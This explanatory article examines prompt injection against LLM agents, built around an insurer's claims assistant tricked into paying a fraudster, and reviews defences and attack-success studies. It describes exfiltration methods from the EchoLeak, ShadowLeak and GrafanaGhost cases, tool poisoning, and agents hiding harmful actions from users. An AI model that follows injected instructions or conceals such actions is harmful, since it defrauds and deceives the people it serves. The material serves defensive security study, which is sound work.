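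Three weeks later, another policyholder emails about a burst pipe under the kitchen sink. The retriever returns the policy clause on escape of water and the planted paragraph, which is about payments for pipe repairs.

The model now has to write a payment request. The policyholder has asked for £180, the clause covers the damage, and the planted paragraph names an account. The system prompt doesn't contradict that paragraph, because whoever wrote the prompt didn't think to say that finance notices don't arrive inside invoices. So the model writes a call to the payment tool with the fraudster's account number.

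The model could ignore the injected paragraph or warn the insurer about it, and the fraudster would then have to file another invoice with different wording. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and suggests that companies watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

If the call goes out, ordinary code checks it. The amount is under £200, the claim is open and the assistant's credentials are valid, so the bank transfer goes through. The assistant then emails the policyholder to say that it has paid the claim. Every conventional program worked as intended. The programmers' mistake was to let the model supply the account number when the insurer already had the right one on file.

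The fraudster never communicated with the policyholder and may not have been online when the money moved. The paragraph is also still in the store, where it could affect the next case involving a burst pipe.

This attack damages integrity, but the fraudster could instead have written the paragraph to breach confidentiality, by telling the assistant to copy details of recent claims from the same street into its next reply to the fraudster. To attack availability, the fraudster could have told the assistant to reread every document in the store before answering a question about pipes. Genuine claims would then wait behind thousands of searches, which the insurer would pay for. The 2026 OWASP list, as quoted by Invicti, describes attackers triggering very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves.

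Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily stop the attack. The insurer could have one agent read email and another make payments, so that the email agent has no access to money. But OWASP warns that an injection can make a less privileged agent ask a more privileged one to act for it. The payment agent would then receive a neatly formatted request from the email agent, which it normally trusts, with no indication that the request came from the invoice.

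### Instructions in images, sound and tool descriptions

Attackers can also plant instructions in images. Many models process images together with text, and some applications first run software that extracts any words from a picture. OWASP gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that examines users' screenshots. An attacker types a message about an ordinary fault and uploads a screenshot containing a request, in small, faint lettering, for a secret key from the system prompt. A filter that checks only the typed message would miss the request.

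Some malicious images contain no words. An attacker can calculate small changes to the pixels that push a model towards a chosen output, and the result still looks like a normal product photo, even to a person who checks it at full size. This takes much more skill than putting white text on a white background, and the most direct methods require the parameters of the model or a similar one.

Audio can carry instructions in much the same way. If the claims assistant transcribes voicemail before the model reads it, a spoken instruction arrives as ordinary text. A model that processes audio directly may also respond to sounds that a listener would miss or take for noise. Respan reports that the prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2026 list covers input even if a human can't read it or see it on screen. According to Respan, the entry also counts a model's own intermediate reasoning as a route for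 injection, since text that the model writes at one step influences the next.

Converting an attack from one medium to another can make it look more trustworthy. OWASP describes an agent in which one model writes a description of an image and passes it to an LLM. If the image contains hidden instructions, the description may include them, and the LLM then receives them from another part of the company's own system. An insurer using such an agent would need to treat the description of a customer's photo with as much suspicion as the photo itself.

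Tool descriptions are an easier place for a supplier to attack. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, call this attack tool poisoning. The tool's code may be harmless while its description contains an added instruction, such as to read a private file and send the contents elsewhere before returning any result. The agent can follow this instruction even when it is using the tool for a trivial task. A supplier can also change the description after a company has approved the tool.

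Huang and colleagues examined seven applications that connect models to such tools, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and found large differences in how well they resisted attacks. They based their risk ratings partly on whether an application keeps instructions, retrieved text and tool output separate and asks the user before it acts. An attack's success therefore depends only partly on the model, and two companies using the same model could face quite different risks.

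### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented attack on an enterprise assistant is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. The researchers showed that anyone able to email an employee could make Copilot send internal information to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

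The attack began with an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording theirs as though they were meant for the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved it along with company documents, putting the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same context window. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many topics in one long email.

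The instructions told the model to pick out sensitive information and add it to the web address of an image. To display an image, a browser sends a request to its address, and whoever runs the server there can read the request, including any data added to the address. Copilot normally stripped outside links from its answers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, describes how the researchers got past this and the remaining defences. They wrote the link in a less common format that the stripping software missed. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so they routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service. The browser then loaded the image automatically, sending the data as part of the request.

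In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls the underlying weakness an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the company makes the model use data that the text's sender had no right to see. Copilot's permissions worked as designed, in that it retrieved only what the employee could read. But it used the employee's access to carry out a stranger's instructions, which makes it a good example of David C's confused deputy.

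Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was disclosed publicly on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This was quicker and more reliable than asking thousands of companies to update, but it also meant that customers waited about four months for a fix they couldn't apply themselves.

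Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that, in both assessments, the flaw was dangerous because an attacker could reach it over a network, with no privileges and no help from the user. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* calls it the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but researchers did this in a controlled test.

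Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, saw less novelty in EchoLeak, which he called an extended variant of an attack already found in a dozen products. He attributed the danger to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The trifecta explains EchoLeak well, and the claims assistant has all three elements. It explains the diverted £180 less well, because the fraudster obtained no private data. An agent without access to private data can still do damage if it can move money or change records.

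Prompt injection also fits awkwardly into older categories of weakness, as the official classification of EchoLeak shows. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw under the general category of injection, which it defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text that another component uses. In SQL, the apostrophe in O'Brien is a special element, and a program can neutralise it. The EchoLeak email was in ordinary English, and no particular character or word made it dangerous.

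Microsoft's fix stopped this attack but did not remove its cause. In March 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot had another flaw with almost the same official description: "AI command injection" that let an outsider obtain information over a network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) rates its severity at 7.1 and notes that, unlike EchoLeak, it required some action by the user. There was again no known exploitation.

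A similar vulnerability, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained hidden instructions for Deep Research to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. Unlike in EchoLeak, where the employee's browser made the request, Deep Research made it from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025.

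### GrafanaGhost and a dispute over what the model did

In April 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a comparable flaw in Grafana, software that companies use to monitor their computer systems and business figures. Grafana includes an AI assistant that helps users interpret this data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) reports Noma's finding that an attacker could have used the assistant to send private data to an outside server without phishing anyone or leaving visible signs.

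As in EchoLeak, the attack sent data out through an image request. Grafana checked that image addresses were internal, but Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* explains that an error in this check let outside addresses pass. Noma also found that a particular keyword in the injected text made the model ignore its safety restrictions. The attacker's instructions could then have the assistant put company data in an image address, and Grafana would request the image.

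Grafana Labs patched the image software but rejected Noma's account of the risk. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told SecurityWeek that there had been "no reasonable way" to exploit the problem. He said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after it had flagged them as malicious. Noma maintained that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran silently, according to daily.dev. In daily.dev's summary, the instructions were on a web page the attacker controlled, not in the logs.

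Both companies have an interest in their own version, since Noma sells protection for AI systems and Grafana Labs sells the product. They may also have tested different things. The address check is conventional code and gives the same result every time it runs on the same address. A model's response can change with the wording of the attack, the earlier conversation and the model version, so one team may see the model follow the malicious instructions where another sees it issue a warning.

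The patch is useful whichever company is right, because it repairs the address check. The assistant can no longer send data out through that image route, even if a prompt injection succeeds.

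## Training models to resist injection and filtering what they read

Many defences against prompt injection depend on a model recognising an attack. Developers can train the main model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or have a separate model inspect the text first. The best models of late 2026 are much harder to fool than older ones, but none of these defences has proved reliable against an attacker who keeps trying.

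### Rules and markers in the context window

The easiest defence to add is a rule in the system prompt. The home insurer could tell its claims assistant never to follow instructions in an attachment. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces such rules back to the release of GPT-3.5. Developers added short instructions, such as one to disable browsing, and attackers soon overrode them by writing the opposite. A more detailed rule may work better, but the model can still fail to follow it.

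The application can also use Spotlighting, which separates trusted text from the rest with special delimiters and tells the model to pay more attention to the trusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. For the burst-pipe claim, the application might put the plumber's invoice between two markers and then repeat that the task is to settle a water damage claim.

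Both techniques assume that an injection distracts the model from its task. But the fraudster's paragraph about a new account for pipe repair payments looks like part of the task, and a reminder to settle the claim might even make the model more likely to use that account. Similarly, when Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching, one successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the model had to take before it could complete the user's request.

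### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of privilege levels for system, developer, user and tool text. The model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. If the system prompt limits payments to £200 and an email contains an instruction to pay £500, the model should keep to the limit.

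The planted account number is harder to resist because it doesn't conflict with anything in the system prompt. The model must also learn that instructions in an invoice have no authority.

Two other training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, focus on this separation between instructions and data. StruQ puts them in separate, marked parts of the input and fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign shows the model two answers to the same input and trains it to prefer the one that ignores the injection over the one that follows it.

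Some researchers want to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model's internal representation of text. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), an overview by the software company Red Hat, describes a method called ASIDE that rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that the same word is represented differently in an email than in an instruction. The application decides which text counts as data. Red Hat prefers this to the instruction hierarchy, in which the model's developer fixes the levels, and says that even the hierarchy's best test result was only about 95%. Red Hat's objection to fixed levels is partly fair. The insurer can choose the level at which it supplies each text, but it can't create a new level that ranks its own surveyors' reports above claimants' emails.

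All this training needs examples of attacks, and a model that sees the same kinds repeatedly may learn to resist only those. OpenAI's answer is GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a group of defenders together, in rounds:

1. The training software chooses a task for a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or one search result.
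2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data. It can try drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack.
3. Code and other models check that the attack stays within the rules, for example that it changes only the permitted text.
4. The defender runs with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

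The defender has to finish the task because a model could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, whereas a varied group of defenders made it look for each model's particular weakness.

OpenAI devoted about as much computing power to GPT-Red as to the equivalent stage of training for its recent products. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker for its browser agent.

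### Filters and false alarms

A guardrail is a separate filter or classifier that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. It is usually a small language model fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. The insurer can add one without changing the main model, which makes guardrails attractive to companies that buy their models.

A filter has to be fast and cheap to run because it reads everything, so it is usually less capable than the model it protects. Red Hat points out that an attacker can exploit this gap by disguising an instruction so that the main model can decode it but the filter can't. A filter as capable as the main model would close the gap but make every request slower and more expensive.

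False alarms are the other difficulty, since ordinary web pages and emails are full of legitimate instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as detectors on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, also trained a small detector on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML, the code behind a web page, and 7.40% in a simpler text format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general-purpose models.

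Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If the insurer receives 10,000 emails a month, 10 of which contain injections, and its filter does as well on emails as the small detector did on HTML pages, it would flag about 135 genuine emails along with the real attacks. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, it would flag about 1,430 genuine emails, and blocking those outright would leave hundreds of policyholders waiting for an answer.

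A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models real tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the detection test. A separate check is therefore worth having even if the same model performs it.

Some detectors examine a model's behaviour instead of the text's appearance. DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs an agent normally and then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON attributes the call to an injection.

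### What OWASP recommends

The prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2025 list recommends most of the defences that a company can apply by itself.

| Defence | Who can apply it | In OWASP's 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules | The insurer | Recommended |
| Marking untrusted text | The insurer | Recommended |
| Training a model to rank instructions | The model's developer, or a company that fine-tunes its own model | Not listed |
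| Automated red-teaming during training | Mainly the model's developer | Not listed, but the entry recommends regular attack simulations |
| Guardrails | The insurer | Recommended, for both inputs and outputs |

Leaving training out makes sense in a list for application developers, since most of them can't retrain the model they use. But choosing a model is also a security decision, and the studies below found very large differences between models.

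The entry doesn't guarantee that its measures will work. *OWASP LLM01:2025*, a commentary on the entry, quotes a passage saying it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention for prompt injection". The same doubt underlies the 2026 edition's central advice, which is to design applications so that a successful attack does little harm.

### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), but researchers use this name for two quantities. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The per-task rate is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises as the attacker makes more attempts. Some researchers instead report the share of tasks in which every attempt fails, which is 100% minus the per-task rate.

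If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the earlier example, where one attempt in 1,000 worked, an attacker needed 1,000 emails for a 63% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the attacker needs 200 emails for about the same chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%).

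Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. But if some tasks are much easier to attack than others, the formula will overestimate how many tasks are compromised, because successful attacks cluster on the easy ones.

One experiment can therefore produce very different headlines. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, report an ASR of about 5% for their best automated method against OpenAI's GPT-5. The figure is 30% when a task counts as broken if any of four attempts succeeds. (Four attempts that average 5% could break at most 20% of tasks, so the two figures must differ in some other way as well.)

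It also matters whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack reuses fixed text, often from a public collection that the defence's designers have already seen, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's defences.

### Twelve defences that had looked sound

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

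Two of the 12 defences mainly targeted jailbreaking. The other ten were Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, a version of SecAlign, Data Sentinel, MELON and four guardrails. The researchers attacked each defence with a method they expected to suit it, usually a program that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

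Static attacks on Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised them above 95%. The attack success rate against a version of SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Three of the four guardrails let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did.

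These results show that a low score against static attacks is poor evidence of security. They don't show how much effort a real attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a generous budget. Their program also had access to the guardrails' confidence scores, which the insurer would never send to a fraudster. But a fraudster who knows which commercial or public filter the insurer uses may be able to get a copy and practise on it. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

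The study also suggested that StruQ and SecAlign had failed because they trained models on attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image recognition, that kind of training had not held up against new attacks. Models became meaningfully more robust only when training kept searching for attacks against the current model. GPT-Red applies this lesson to language models.

### A public competition with 13 models

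The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tested models against human attackers instead of automated attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models from late 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

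An attack generally succeeded only if it made the model do something harmful and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controlled the text of a marketing email, had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The concealment requirement makes the published rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for its final answer. The higher figure is more relevant to the insurer, because if the claims assistant pays a stranger £180 and then discloses the payment, the insurer has still lost the money.

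In other ways, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants saw the conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to cause. A fraudster would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the models' vulnerability within a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also show why the repeated-attempts formula should be used with care. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in only 13, or 35%. The successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, so a company's risk depends heavily on whether its application resembles one of them.

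More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with their vulnerability, and the correlation could have been chance. Training seems to matter more than general ability, although training specifically against injection did not guarantee robustness. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, was in the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), which were generally less robust.

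*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how attacks carried over between models. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past a strong model can therefore often reuse it against companies that use weaker ones.

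### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI rebuilt the arena's scenarios to compare GPT-Red with people. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

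Training against GPT-Red clearly made GPT-5.6 more robust, but the size of the improvement varies between results. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues report that indirect injections succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts in the copy of the arena. They also kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and some whole types of task, out of training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

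The 0.05% figure is the least informative of these results for a company worried about hidden instructions in invoices. The hardest tests are more useful, since a serious attacker will not send an average attack. OpenAI also ran all these tests itself, using its own attacker against a model it had trained. GPT-Red had less practice with images and long conversations, so GPT-5.6 may have gained less protection against attacks that use them.

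### Real injections, before and after adaptation

Chen and colleagues started with injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, they first tried the original injection. If it failed, a program analyzed the agent's actions and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives per-task success rates separately for attacks that only had to change the agent's answer and those that had to change something in the system, such as a file or a message.

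| Target model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, system change | Adapted, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
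| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but it failed on more than twice as many tasks once the attacks could adapt. A company choosing between them on the static results would therefore have picked the model more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates in the static test but the highest in the adaptive test. Some of the increase may come from making up to 64 attempts instead of one, rather than from better wording, but a real attacker can also retry and reword.

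The last two columns show that Claude Sonnet 5 was about five times as likely to give a corrupted answer as to take a forbidden action, which matters when deciding what to let a model do. The insurer might tolerate 7.90% for small payments if it has other checks in place. It should worry more about an assistant that reads a repairer's report and advises staff on whether to accept a claim, because an attacker would only need to corrupt the answer.

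### Teams of agents against the newest models

By autumn 2026, human attacks collected in the arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). To test whether developers had solved the problem, these Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker.

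Their attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Each agent can test 20 attacks on the target, which makes 320 per scenario.

The attacker's goals were harmless. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to leak a password simply because it recognises that leaking passwords is bad, so Kurakin and colleagues used harmless goals to test whether it follows instructions from a source that has no right to give them. This test is relevant to the claims assistant because a £180 payment to a plumber also looks harmless. But the fraudster's request may be harder to spot than the blood pressure one because it is closely related to the user's task.

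Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, resisted the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 34% to 10%, and the three open-weight models resisted in only 1%.

The drop for Gemini 4 Argon is larger than extra attempts alone would explain. The agents broke 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 26%. The agents may have improved as they shared what they learned, although with 100 scenarios part of the difference could be chance.

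The attacker's ability mattered as much as its budget. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. When the researchers used any of three weaker Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, no attack succeeded in any scenario within 150 attempts. A developer that tested only with those weaker models could have reported perfect resistance. A model's measured robustness can also fall as better attackers become available, even if the model doesn't change.

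Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally surround the Gemini models. This was right for studying the models themselves, but the 66% figure therefore doesn't describe the product a customer would use. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, attackers and attempt limits, so comparing them doesn't show how much the defences helped.

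### Why the percentages don't form a league table

The studies behind Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% figure and Gemini 4 Argon's failure in 34% of scenarios measured different things, so the two results don't show that Claude Opus 4.5 is far safer.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Attempts | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Varies, to match each defence's original test | Large budgets | Varies |
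| Dziemian and colleagues | Successful attempts | No fixed limit per scenario | Harmful and usually concealed |
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks broken at least once | Up to 64 per task | Taken from injections on real websites and an earlier collection |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios that withstood every attempt | 150 or 320 per scenario | Harmless and unrelated to the user's task |

The same weakness can produce very different attack success rates depending on whether attempts or tasks are counted. If every attempt on Claude Sonnet 5 had the same independent chance of success, a per-attempt rate of about 0.57% would be enough to break 30.66% of tasks within 64 attempts. That per-attempt rate is close to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the arena, but the attackers and tasks were different, so the calculation doesn't show that the two models are equally robust.

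Comparisons within a study are safer because each model faced similar conditions. They indicate that training has made some models much more resistant than others, so the insurer can reduce its risk considerably by choosing a more resistant model. No model in these studies resisted every attack, not even those that had seemed almost immune to older ones.

The insurer can influence how many attempts an attacker gets by limiting how many emails it processes from one sender and investigating when a filter flags several similar messages. But these measures affect only the attempts that reach the insurer. GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before moving to the real one, and a fraudster with access to the same model as the insurer could build a rough copy of the claims assistant and practise on that.

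## Limiting what a deceived model can do

OWASP's 2026 edition, as Invicti quotes it, advises companies to build the system around the model so that "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". Companies should still use filters and choose resistant models, but Citadelo explains that these now rank below limits on what the model can do and where its output can go. The home insurer should therefore plan on the assumption that its claims assistant will at some point accept a forged invoice.

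### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency, or giving a model more power than its job requires, to three causes:

- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the task doesn't need. A company might want a tool for reading documents and buy one that also deletes them.
- Excessive permissions means that a tool's account on another system has too much access, such as a database login that can change records when the tool only reads them.
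- Excessive autonomy means that the application takes high-impact actions without an independent check.

OWASP describes a personal assistant that summarises incoming email using a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with a tool that only reads email, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". Any one of these is enough, so a developer who applies all three can get one wrong and still prevent the attack.

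The claims assistant's payment tool accepts any account number, its search covers every customer's file, and it can pay up to £200 without approval. The insurer can restrict the accounts and files fairly easily. Giving up unapproved payments is harder because paying small claims unaided is a large part of why the insurer wanted an assistant.

To address excessive agency, OWASP's Steve Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

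### Narrow tools

To stop the burst-pipe fraud, the insurer could replace the payment tool with one that accepts only a claim number and an amount, and looks up the account in the customer's record. The model then cannot name a different account, however convincing the invoice is. OWASP likewise advises developers to build specific tools instead of open-ended ones, such as those that run any command or fetch any web address.

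Some policyholders will want the insurer to pay their plumber directly, which the new payment tool can't do. The insurer could add a list of approved tradespeople, but someone would have to vet them. The insurer also has to check what the assistant's other tools can do. If one of them can update a customer's bank details, the fraudster can get the assistant to change them first and then pay the claim.

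OWASP also warns about tools that a team tried during development and later replaced but never disconnected. Removing them takes almost no effort if someone keeps a list of what the assistant can call.

### The user's own permissions

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. For an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, OWASP recommends using only that person's permissions. This would prevent the claims assistant from carrying out the planted instruction to copy details of recent claims from the same street. If each search runs with the permissions of the policyholder who sent the email, it can't return the neighbours' files.

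The insurer would first have to know who sent the email. Sender addresses are easy to forge, so policyholders might have to log in before the assistant opens their file. The assistant would also lose access to notes from other people's claims, which help it treat similar cases alike, unless the insurer made anonymous versions.

This control protects less when the user has broad access, as EchoLeak showed. A claims handler using the assistant would create a similar risk if they could open 5,000 files.

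### A policy check on every tool call

The ordinary code between the model and its tools can allow a call, refuse it or hold it for approval. OWASP recommends applying such checks to every request to another system, a principle called complete mediation. It also recommends enforcing permissions in that system instead of relying on the model to determine what is allowed.

The claims assistant's check might confirm that the claim is open, that nobody has already paid the same invoice, and that the customer's bank details haven't changed in the past 30 days. The code can verify all of this from the insurer's own records. The rules also have to cover combinations of calls, because a limit of £200 per payment won't stop a fraudster who submits ten claims for £190.

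Companies can increasingly buy or download software for such checks. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, points in an agent's work where outside software can intervene, so that a company can reuse its rules when it changes agent software. Microsoft offers an open-source toolkit that checks calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's similarly named Agent Control Specification covers what should happen when the check itself fails. The insurer would probably want payments to stop in that case, but then a fault in one small program would delay every claim.

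### Human approval

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. Citadelo's examples include sending, deleting, paying and changing permissions. For the insurer, human approval could stop a fraudulent payment that satisfies every rule but looks odd to an experienced claims handler.

Requiring approval for every action takes a lot of time. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 emails the insurer receives each month lead to a payment. At two minutes per approval, staff would spend 200 hours a month approving payments, and policyholders would wait longer for their money.

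People also stop paying attention to permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 93% of prompts and that experienced users switched to automatic approval more than 40% of the time. It concludes that human approval wasn't working as a meaningful security control. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are presumably legitimate. The share of harmful requests that people reject would be a better measure, and the insurer could estimate it by occasionally adding a fake harmful request to the queue.

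The insurer can make approval more useful by reserving it for unusual cases, such as a first payment to a new account. The approval screen should show facts from the insurer's records next to the original invoice. If it shows only the assistant's summary, an attacker who has fooled the assistant may fool the approver too.

### Model output and outbound channels

A model's output can do harm even without a tool call, because other software acts on it, as the browser did in EchoLeak. The 2026 entry on improper output handling also covers command-line windows that act on hidden control characters. Citadelo advises treating model output as untrusted input and cleaning it before it reaches a browser, database or other system.

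The claims assistant could send its replies as plain text, so that an injected instruction can't hide a customer's details in an image address. The replies would look less polished and couldn't include clickable links. Allowing only approved websites would be less restrictive, but the EchoLeak and GrafanaGhost attacks both got past such checks.

The insurer should also restrict which outside servers the assistant's software can contact. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment, to limit a model's access to networks and internal services and make data harder to steal. The insurer would then have to approve each new outside service, such as an address checker, before the assistant could use it.

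The assistant still has to answer emails, and each reply can carry data out of the company. Even if the insurer allowed replies only to the address on the customer's file, the fraudster in the earlier example could have received the neighbours' details, because the fraudster was also a customer. Limiting what the assistant can retrieve gives better protection here than limiting where it can send replies.

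### Limits on computing and payments

To protect availability, OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given period. This would help if somebody sent the claims address hundreds of emails, but not against the planted instruction to reread every document in the store, because the email that triggers the rereading counts as one request.

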